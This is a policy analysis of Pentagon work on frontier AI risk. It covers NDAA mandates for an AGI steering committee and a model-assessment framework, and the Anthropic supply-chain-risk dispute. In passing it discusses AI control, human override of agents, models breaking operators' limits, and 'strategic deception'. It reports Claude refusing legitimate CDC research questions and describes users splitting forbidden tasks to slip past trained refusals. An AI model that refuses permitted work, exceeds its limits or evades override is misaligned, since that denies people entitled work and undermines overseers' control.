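| Work | Main problem |
|---|---|
| AIQ | Reliability |
| CLARA | Reliability |
| CDAO trials of medical chatbots | Reliability |
| GARD | Security against attackers |
| SABER | Security against attackers |
| AI Security Center guidance, including section 6601 | Security against attackers |
| Benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | Dangerous capabilities (cyber) |
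| Task force with CAISI | Dangerous capabilities |
| October 2026 practices on control incidents | Models that exceed their operators' limits |

Three of these nine efforts deal with dangerous capabilities or models that might pursue their own aims. The count is rough because it gives a guidance document the same weight as a research programme and omits secret work. For example, the NSA must learn a good deal about what a model like Mythos can do from its trials of it, although the agency also wants to use the model.

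The group on control contains the least work. The October practices give organisations useful advice on how to respond when an agent breaks its limits, but they are not research into why agents do so or how to prevent it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did recommend that DARPA lead a programme, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on adversarial robustness, interpretability and AI control. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and control means methods for using a model safely even if it might be untrustworthy. The plan set no budget or deadline for the programme. AIQ and SABER began before the plan, and CLARA concerns reasoning that people can check rather than models that resist control.

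Since the start of 2025 the department has added more technical work than it has cut. DARPA has funded AIQ's contractors and started SABER and CLARA, Congress has given the AI Security Center a new duty, and the president has given the NSA its benchmarking role. The main cuts have been to staff who check the results. The Responsible AI Division is badly short of staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, to shrink from 94 people to about 45. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

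A smaller office will find it harder to challenge an armed service's claims about an AI system, particularly one whose supplier replaces the model every few months. The department may lose little if the services' own testers are as rigorous as the Director's, but those testers answer to the services that want the weapons, whereas the Director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary.

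## What has Congress told the Pentagon to do about advanced AI?

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for AI systems more capable than any that exist, and to develop a common method for assessing the models it uses. Both orders are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Almost a year later, there is no public sign that the department has created the committee meant to do the planning. The assessment method is not due until June 2027.

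The NDAA is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, so people who want a law on AI often try to attach it to that bill. Kraus notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the defence bill. Supporters of an AI provision may have chosen the NDAA only because it was sure to pass, so the provision doesn't necessarily show that Congress thought the Pentagon was neglecting AI. The 2026 act had nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up adoption, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI.

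### A committee to prepare for AGI

Congress set out the planning task in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The Secretary of Defense had until 1 April 2026 to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, with the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs as co-chairs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the services, four under secretaries and the head of the CDAO. The committee must:

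- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI, and for reducing their risks;
- forecast how frontier models, AI agents, new kinds of chip and other technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess how adversaries might use AI, including any attempt to build AGI;
- analyse how putting advanced AI into the department's networks would affect future commanders;
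- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with ethical, policy and technical guardrails;
- propose defences against adversaries who use advanced AI.

The strategy for adoption and oversight comes closest to addressing loss of control. It must cover whether people can override an AI system through "technical, policy, or other operational controls". If an agent were rerouting supply convoys and an officer wanted it to stop, a technical control might cut its network access, while a policy control might require it to wait for approval before each change. The committee would have to consider whether either control would work in practice, and what a commander would lose by relying on it.

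Congress ordered the department to assess whether people can override its AI, but not to guarantee that they can. The guardrails must preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical", which leaves the department to judge what is practical. The duties concern the department's own AI and its adversaries' AI. If a company's unreleased model escaped from a test, that would matter to the forecasts, but Congress did not ask the committee to plan a response.

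The act does not define AGI, but the first duty covers any system more advanced than existing ones, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. A committee that wanted to avoid the subject would therefore gain little by defining AGI so strictly that it seemed decades away.

The list of members includes the officials who buy and deploy AI. It omits the Under Secretary for Policy, who must approve autonomous weapons before development and fielding, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the department's most independent tester, whose staff Hegseth cut by about half. The Secretary can add both.

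### Has the committee met?

Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by 30 June 2026 showing whether the department had created the committee on time or held a first meeting. Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no later sign of a meeting or publication. The committee may still exist, because the law does not require the department to announce it. Congress required only that the committee meet at least once every three months and that the Deputy Secretary send a report to the defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, and the department must publish the unclassified part.

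The department has been more open about AI adoption. In May 2026 the CDAO announced a task force to help units use generative AI (Collins, 2026). It was planned as a 180-day pilot led by an Air Force captain and an Army captain. A task force that works with units throughout the military has more reason to seek publicity than a committee of senior officials, so the contrast is only weak evidence of neglect. But the Responsible AI Working Council went a long time between meetings, so it would not be surprising if another committee did little work.

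The committee would have had trouble doing all this work even if it had started on time. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget, and its busy members may hand the work to subordinates with less authority. A colonel can draft a competent report on AGI, but probably can't settle a dispute between two under secretaries about who may shut down a model. The committee doesn't have to produce anything else before it expires on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due.

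Some members of Congress have tried to keep the committee on the department's agenda. On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth suggesting topics for the committee and requesting a staff briefing within 60 days. It is unclear whether he received the briefing. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent", a reasonable description a month before the committee's deadline.

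Senator Jim Banks's suggestions, published by his office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), are almost all about China. He asks whether AI could become so good at AI research that it rapidly improves itself, a process called recursive improvement, and whether this could give one country a lasting lead. People who worry about loss of control also ask about recursive improvement, but their concern is that systems that improve quickly leave less time to notice a fault. Banks also asks how the United States would detect AI development in secret Chinese data centres. The answer would help both intelligence officers and anyone trying to verify a negotiated pause.

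### A common method for assessing models

The other main order, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), concerns models that the department already uses or may soon buy. Congress told the Secretary to form a cross-functional team, drawn from several offices, under the head of the CDAO. The team must write a standard framework for assessing models' performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. It must also set up a process for approving each model's uses and decide how thorough an assessment should be based on the risk of each use.

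The framework must include procedures for using assessments by agencies outside the department. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is an obvious source. If CAISI found that a model helped users make a biological weapon, the Pentagon could use the finding without repeating the test. Congress did not require the framework to cover dangerous capabilities or attempts to evade control, but the team can add them.

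| Deadline | What the department must do | Section | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Create the steering committee | 1535 | No public sign |
| 1 June 2026 | Create the assessment team | 1533 | Unclear |
| 1 January 2027 | Name offices to lead on different uses of AI | 1533 | Not yet due |
| 31 January 2027 | Send Congress the steering committee's report | 1535 | Not yet due |
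| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems | 1533 | Not yet due |

Congress required a briefing within 30 days of each step under section 1533, so the defence committees should know whether the team exists even if the public does not. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the steering committee would have benefited from the same rule.

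They also worry that the timetable is too slow. The department has just over two years from the act's passage to finish its assessments, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. A model that the department adopted in early 2026 may have had several successors by the time anyone assesses it under the framework. Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, made the mismatch worse by giving the department 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to update its buying procedures so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. The framework for assessing those models is due eight months later.

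There are sensible reasons for a long timetable, since a rushed framework might measure the wrong things and Congress sometimes sets deadlines that agencies cannot meet. The department could reduce the problem by testing new models under interim rules, which the act neither prohibits nor requires.

The definition of a "major" AI system may leave a larger gap, because only major systems must go through the assessment. A system counts as major only if it is in operational use, not just in research or testing, affects an important information system, and has at least 500 users in the department each year. GenAI.mil, with its two million weekly users, would easily meet the user threshold. An agent that helped forty planners choose targets would not, although its mistakes could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only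 a few users.

The team's leader, the head of the CDAO, also has two jobs that can conflict: deploying models quickly under the January strategy and writing the standards that might delay them. Congress seems to have seen little conflict, since it made both evaluation and enabling "rapid development or procurement" part of the team's purpose. One office can do both jobs well if it finds faults early, but an official judged on adoption has a reason to choose tests that most models will pass.

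### Duties on weapons and security

Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and to explain why. The requirement does not limit how many waivers the Pentagon may grant. Basumallik and colleagues describe the earlier steps Congress took. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing on any change to the directive, and the 2025 act required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

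Section 1513 requires a framework for protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and corrupted training data. When applying it to contractors, the department must weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Hegseth made a general judgment about this in January 2026, after the act had become law, when his strategy put the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". The act requires officials to make the comparison for each set of security requirements, so they cannot rely on a general statement like his. Section 1513 and section 6601, which concerns guidance from the NSA, mainly deal with protection against attackers.

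### Who asked for these provisions?

The steering committee began as a proposal by Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. In July 2025 he introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same co-chairs, members and dates as the committee in the final act. Rounds defined AGI as systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

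His bill was mainly a plan for adopting AGI. It called for "ethical and policy guardrails" but also for new ways to pay for the technology, such as loans and promises to buy it. The final version has much more about risk. Lawmakers dropped the financing and the definition of AGI, and added the policy on reducing risks, the technical guardrails, the study of human override and the quarterly meetings. The new name appeared in the compromise text that House and Senate negotiators released in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

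Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, claims some of the credit. It says that the final section combined ideas from section 1626 of the Senate's defence bill and section 235 of the House's, and that the group helped shape both. It also says it helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations and advocated directly for section 1513. Groups that depend on donors have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and this account does not identify which words the group suggested. But the group claims different degrees of involvement in different sections, and none in some that it praises, which makes its account more believable than a general claim of influence.

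Congress could also approve the steering committee easily because it cost companies nothing. Banks had less success in 2025 with a proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American firms before selling them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chipmaker Nvidia, with support from the White House, led a lobbying effort to remove the proposal from the same defence bill. The committee's approval therefore shows that few people objected to studying AGI, but it doesn't show that Congress would accept a costly restriction to reduce the risk.

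### The fiscal 2027 bill

In 2026 some lawmakers tried to give the department a more permanent role. With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, asked in March for the Pentagon's annual report on China's military to assess progress towards AGI. Its *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) also asked for the CDAO's responsibilities to include threats from AGI.

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much fuller version of the second idea in June. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the CDAO. Its staff would run war games about crises involving advanced AI, identify gaps in the department's legal powers, and write plans for responding to such crises, including how to coordinate with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters.

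The amendment addresses frontier risk more directly than anything in the 2026 act. Harrigan wanted the department to define several levels of AGI, partly by a model's autonomy and its capacity for "strategic deception". All generals and admirals would study AI safety, alignment and control. New staff would have to meet standards of expertise, including in safety and alignment research, and at least half of the technical staff would need a graduate education or equivalent experience.

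The initiative would still depend heavily on industry. Its staff would review AI companies' plans for managing risk and spend at least 90 days at a time working at leading AI laboratories. These placements would probably be the quickest way to acquire expertise the department lacks, but they might also lead officials to adopt the companies' view of which dangers matter.

Harrigan also asked the department to assess whether it should build AGI itself in a secret, centralised project. That might give the government more control over how people develop and test the most capable models, but it might also make the danger worse. Jim Mitre, who helped the Pentagon set up the CDAO, warned in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that an effort like the Manhattan Project could push China into a race to build AGI.

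It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. The Senate Armed Services Committee's own AI provisions deal with systems closer to use, and its summary of them does not mention AGI. The provisions would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. They would also require security standards for AI agents and a study of whether troops who rely on AI are losing essential skills. That study is relevant to human control because an officer who can no longer plan a convoy without an agent may not know when to overrule it.

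Writing the review into law could matter a good deal, because Hegseth's team for removing barriers has no authority to waive a statute. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not address the directive's existing waiver process, so that process may or may not survive. The less detailed House version would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the human commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force.

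The same Senate bill would order the department to build the means to use AI agents "at scale and speed", so Congress is asking for both more safeguards and faster adoption. In October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to use the bill to strengthen protections, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

None of this is law yet. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The final text was still unpublished on 4 December. Eastland reported that negotiators had agreed to attach three measures on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that the package could appear within days. The provisions on weapons, agents and AGI could all be changed or dropped in the final text.

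### Did the Pentagon have to be told?

These orders could mean that the department was ignoring AGI until Congress intervened, or that Congress formalized work that people inside the department already wanted.

The record on model assessment better supports the view that Congress built on existing work. In 2024, the CDAO hired Scale AI to design a testing framework for language models and joined a government task force on the national security risks of AI. Section 1533 added deadlines, a wider membership and briefings. It may also have protected that work, since a leader in a hurry can drop a pilot project more easily than a legal duty.

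On AGI, the evidence suggests more that Congress had to tell the department to act than that the department asked for the mandate. Hegseth signed his strategy 22 days after the act became law, and it contains detailed orders for deploying models but no instructions for what to do if an agent escapes control. Public accounts of the steering committee's origins name a senator and a campaign group, but no Pentagon official who asked for it. This is not conclusive, because departments often make requests to Congress in private. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon, so lawmakers may also have imposed duties that they would once have requested informally.

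Some people in and around the department were taking AGI seriously, though that does not mean the department had assigned anyone to work on it. Mitre told RAND in May 2025, two months before Rounds introduced his bill, that the US government was not well prepared for AGI. He thought that technologists who raised the alarm were "a little out of their depth" on national security, and that many security experts had not kept up with the technology. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, many respondents had served in the department, and most expected an AGI-like system within a decade.

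A law can help such people. Pentagon offices compete for money and for their leaders' attention, and Hegseth reviews his main AI projects every month. An official would find it hard to justify spending six months studying how to override an advanced agent unless the law required it. Most likely, then, some staff wanted to do the work, but the department's leaders had not made it a priority, so Congress had to.

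The public part of the committee's report will be the best evidence of whether the order worked. If it sets out when commanders should withdraw a model, who can order the withdrawal and how they would know that the model had stopped, it will go further than the department's existing rules. If it mostly repeats those rules and adds a chapter on China, the order will have produced little preparation. A new Congress will judge the report. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

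## Who decides the limits on military use of frontier models?

In early 2026 the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no interest in either use. It objected mainly to a supplier having the power to forbid them, so much of the dispute was about authority rather than safety.

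### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed in detail, because the judge, Rita Lin, had both sides' emails. The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude were looser than those for commercial customers. By January 2026 they allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

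The department seemed comfortable with these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies signed contracts with the same ceiling, according to Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

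The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Pentagon negotiators told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

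Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wanted to.

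Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential.

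Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that wider ban.

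### Two laws and two rulings

A supply-chain risk designation lets the department keep a company's products out of sensitive systems, even when other contractors supply them. The government normally reserves the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan article that draws on CNBC's reporting. Hegseth signed Anthropic's designation on 3 March under two laws, and the company challenged the use of each law in a different court.

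| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company felt the military had crossed a red line. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. The model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot see what users type, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government produced nothing to contradict this, and its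 lawyers instead raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

Lin found that many suppliers could attempt the same thing, so this risk did not set Anthropic apart. By the government's own account, the difference was that officials had lost trust in the company, which they blamed largely on its public criticism. Lin concluded that they had retaliated against protected speech. Michael's conduct supported her view. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

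The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the 2018 law covers a product that might fail at a dangerous moment, whatever its maker's motives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The judges also thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply an altered update, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain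 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed executive had questioned a use of Claude to a software supplier, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it. Still, a refusal that would only delay a researcher could lead to deaths in combat, and the judges deferred to the department on national security.

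The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that the older law requires a hostile motive, or that Anthropic had none. The courts did disagree about free speech, and neither decided whether Claude is fit to control a weapon.

### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

One designation is therefore void and the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.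 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

The department has been leaving Anthropic anyway, though the military still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September officials were set to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

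On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic remained a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans are much broader than the two that Anthropic defended in court. He may have meant the stricter terms for ordinary commercial customers, which could include defence contractors, but he did not explain. The dispute has not crippled Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November at a company valuation of almost $2 trillion, though Lin's orders limited the damage.

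### The case for the department

Hegseth argued that the president and the public, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do within the law. American voters can remove a president and elect a Congress that rewrites the law on surveillance or war, but they cannot remove Dario Amodei. People who dislike this administration also have reason to take the principle seriously, because a supplier with different politics might refuse to let its model help defend an ally, and voters would have no way to overrule it.

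The department also makes the practical argument that a commander who builds a plan around a model needs to know it will work on every lawful task. Phrases such as "mass surveillance" are vague, so someone has to interpret them, perhaps during an operation. Michael told the district court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Such a call would be useless in his example, where the United States has 90 seconds to stop a missile. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI taking the work and keeping control over lawful uses.

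These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. The designation goes further because it also applies to Claude inside other companies' products. Michael argued on CNBC that the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they cannot use for that work puts its supply chain at risk. This could justify keeping Claude out of weapons programmes, but not Trump's order to every federal agency, including those with no role in national security.

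### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic presented its limits as based on a manufacturer's knowledge of its own product. Amodei wrote that they came from understanding how the models behave and fail, rather than from second-guessing the military's expertise. An aircraft engine maker might likewise refuse to approve an engine for altitudes at which it has never run, because the air force's authority to decide where to fly does not make the engine reliable there.

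Anthropic's separate argument about surveillance law is that a promise to stay within the law protects people only as well as the law does. Suppose an agency lawfully holds billions of records showing where phones have been. Its analysts could never read them all, which limits the harm, but a model could read them and profile everyone who attended a protest. If legislators wrote the rules when such work would have needed thousands of staff, it might be lawful even though no one decided to allow it. Existing rules also leave room for autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 does not ban.

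But reliability can improve, so a ban based on unreliability should come with a test that a better model could pass. The surveillance limit would probably remain even if Claude worked perfectly, because, as Harris and Cho report, Anthropic also calls mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Many people share that moral position, but knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority on moral questions.

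Anthropic's motives were probably mixed. It has built its reputation on safety, and public use of Claude surged after the government's actions. But the company estimated that those actions, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Which claims were about safety?

Both sides mixed claims about safety with claims about authority:

| Claim | Who made it | Mainly about |
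|---|---|---|
| Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic | Safety |
| Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended | Anthropic | Safety |
| The law has not caught up with AI surveillance, so a supplier should set a limit | Anthropic | Authority |
| Elected government, not a supplier, chooses among lawful uses | Department | Authority |
| Claude might refuse a task during an operation | Department | Safety |
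| Anthropic might tamper with a future model | Department | Security |

Anthropic feared that Claude would make mistakes if the military relied on it for too much, and the department feared that Claude would refuse necessary tasks. Both worried about whether military AI would work as its commanders intend. Neither based its case on the risk of Claude escaping human control, so the dispute is weak evidence of what the Pentagon thinks about frontier risk.

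Some of the department's supporters used arguments about frontier risk. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that in November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI in support of the Pentagon. There is some logic to this, because a company that warns about its technology should expect customers to take the warning seriously.

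But the same reasoning applies to every frontier model. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability were the department's real concern, replacing Claude with a competitor's model would do little to address it.

### What other companies accepted

By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, these contracts allow any lawful use. His remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that most accepted this condition with little resistance.

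OpenAI's position is harder to classify. It announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time Hegseth cut off Anthropic, and on 8 July it published principles for national security work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three limits that OpenAI says are in its contracts with the department. The department may not use the company's technology for mass surveillance within the United States, let it direct autonomous weapons, or have it make high-stakes decisions automatically. As written, these limits cover both uses that Anthropic refused and add a third.

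It is unclear why the department would accept from OpenAI what it had punished Anthropic for demanding, but the exact wording may explain it. A ban on directing autonomous weapons that applies only where the law already requires human control would add almost nothing to existing rules, while an unconditional ban would add a lot. The summary in OpenAI's principles is too short to show which kind of ban OpenAI has.

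OpenAI also claims a smaller role for itself. It wrote that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. The department may find this position easier to accept than a company's red line, even if the practical limits are similar.

Amodei gave a harsher explanation in a leaked memo to his staff, calling the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business. Lin's findings suggest another possibility, that officials could tolerate limits as long as the company did not defend them in public. She thought officials might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it.

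### How a limit can fail

A limit in a contract works only if someone notices a breach. Anthropic could not enforce its Pentagon terms by technical means. Claude Gov includes monitoring software that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. If an analyst used Claude to profile protesters, the company might learn of it only from a journalist or a whistleblower.

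Even if a breach came to light, it might be hard to prove. Lawyers could argue about whether a thousand profiles amount to "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's terms leave similar room for argument. If its model chose the area where a drone patrolled and the drone's own software picked the targets, someone would have to decide whether the model was directing the weapon.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This limit applies even inside a classified network, and nobody has to monitor the users. But the model has only the information its users and tools provide, so a user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps or describe a real strike as an exercise. The model may also refuse legitimate work, as happened at the CDC. Anthropic could not quickly correct a refusal for an officer in the middle of an operation, because it has to train a new model to replace the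 old one.

Company staff can use judgement in cases that a contract or a model handles badly, for example by approving an exception or asking about a use that looks wrong. To do this well, they need security clearances, information about what the military is doing, and enough time. They also need to be able to ask questions without consequences, but Michael cited the executive's question about an operation as evidence of hostility. Staff can still decline to supply the next model, though that would not stop misuse of the current one.

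A supplier depends heavily on the Defense Department's good faith, whatever the terms of its contract. A limit set by statute would be easier to enforce, because courts, inspectors general and congressional committees can obtain records that a company cannot. A statutory limit would also answer the department's objection that nobody elected the people setting the rules.

### Wanting Mythos while distrusting Anthropic

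While the department's lawyers argued that it could not trust Anthropic, other officials wanted the company's newest model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a project to use it for cyber defence. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model externally. On 17 April Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials. The NSA began deploying the model around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited.

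The government is clearly interested in Mythos, since Michael himself told CNBC in May that it was "a separate national security moment", but the evidence for the NSA's use of it comes from press reports. The government did not explain to Lin why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

The department could have defended its interest in Mythos by arguing that an agency can study a model in isolation without trusting it in a weapon, and that a model unusually good at hacking is worth studying whoever made it. This defence suits laboratory tests better than the reported trials against Chinese and Russian networks, where an unreliable model could do real damage. The interest in Mythos therefore weakens the claim that officials truly feared sabotage by Anthropic, but not the argument that a supplier should have no veto over military use.

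### Did the Pentagon reject the safety concern?

For the most part, the department rejected Anthropic's right to act on the concern, not the concern itself, which Hegseth called understandable. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, accepting the two limits would have barely restricted the department at the time.

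Parnell's assurance is weaker than a contract term because the department can change its mind without asking anyone. Two months later, the department approved a targeting doctrine in which it anticipates completely autonomous systems. Officials also did not answer Amodei's claim about reliability. They test each Claude model before using it, but Michael's memorandum was about whether the department could trust Anthropic, and the government gave Lin no results showing that Claude could choose targets safely. Testers could have checked Amodei's claim by comparing Claude's errors in simulated engagements with those of trained officers.

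In this dispute, the department gave up a model that Hegseth had praised and rushed to move its classified work elsewhere. It accepted this disruption to keep the final say over lawful uses, rather than for safety reasons.

The episode may also make suppliers less willing to raise safety concerns. In October, 17 former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. They argued that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers had already filed a brief supporting Anthropic, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records.

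The designation has not deterred every company, since OpenAI published its limits four months later. But if an engineer at another supplier found that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers in fog, her managers would have to weigh warning the Pentagon against the risk of being treated as Anthropic was. If they kept quiet, the department's own testers would have to find the fault.

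## Who has driven the debate on frontier AI risk, and what does the Pentagon take from outside?

AI researchers and companies made frontier AI risk a public issue and have supplied most of the public evidence about it. The Pentagon had little visible part in the warnings of 2023 or in the main events of summer 2026. Its role grew in October 2026, when one of its officials took charge of designing the system companies will use to report dangerous incidents to the government. The department also relies on outsiders for forecasts, staff and analysis.

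### The warnings of 2023

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat preventing human extinction by AI as a priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, had left Google earlier that month to speak freely about the dangers. The Pentagon's best-known contribution to the debate that spring was to reject a pause in AI development.

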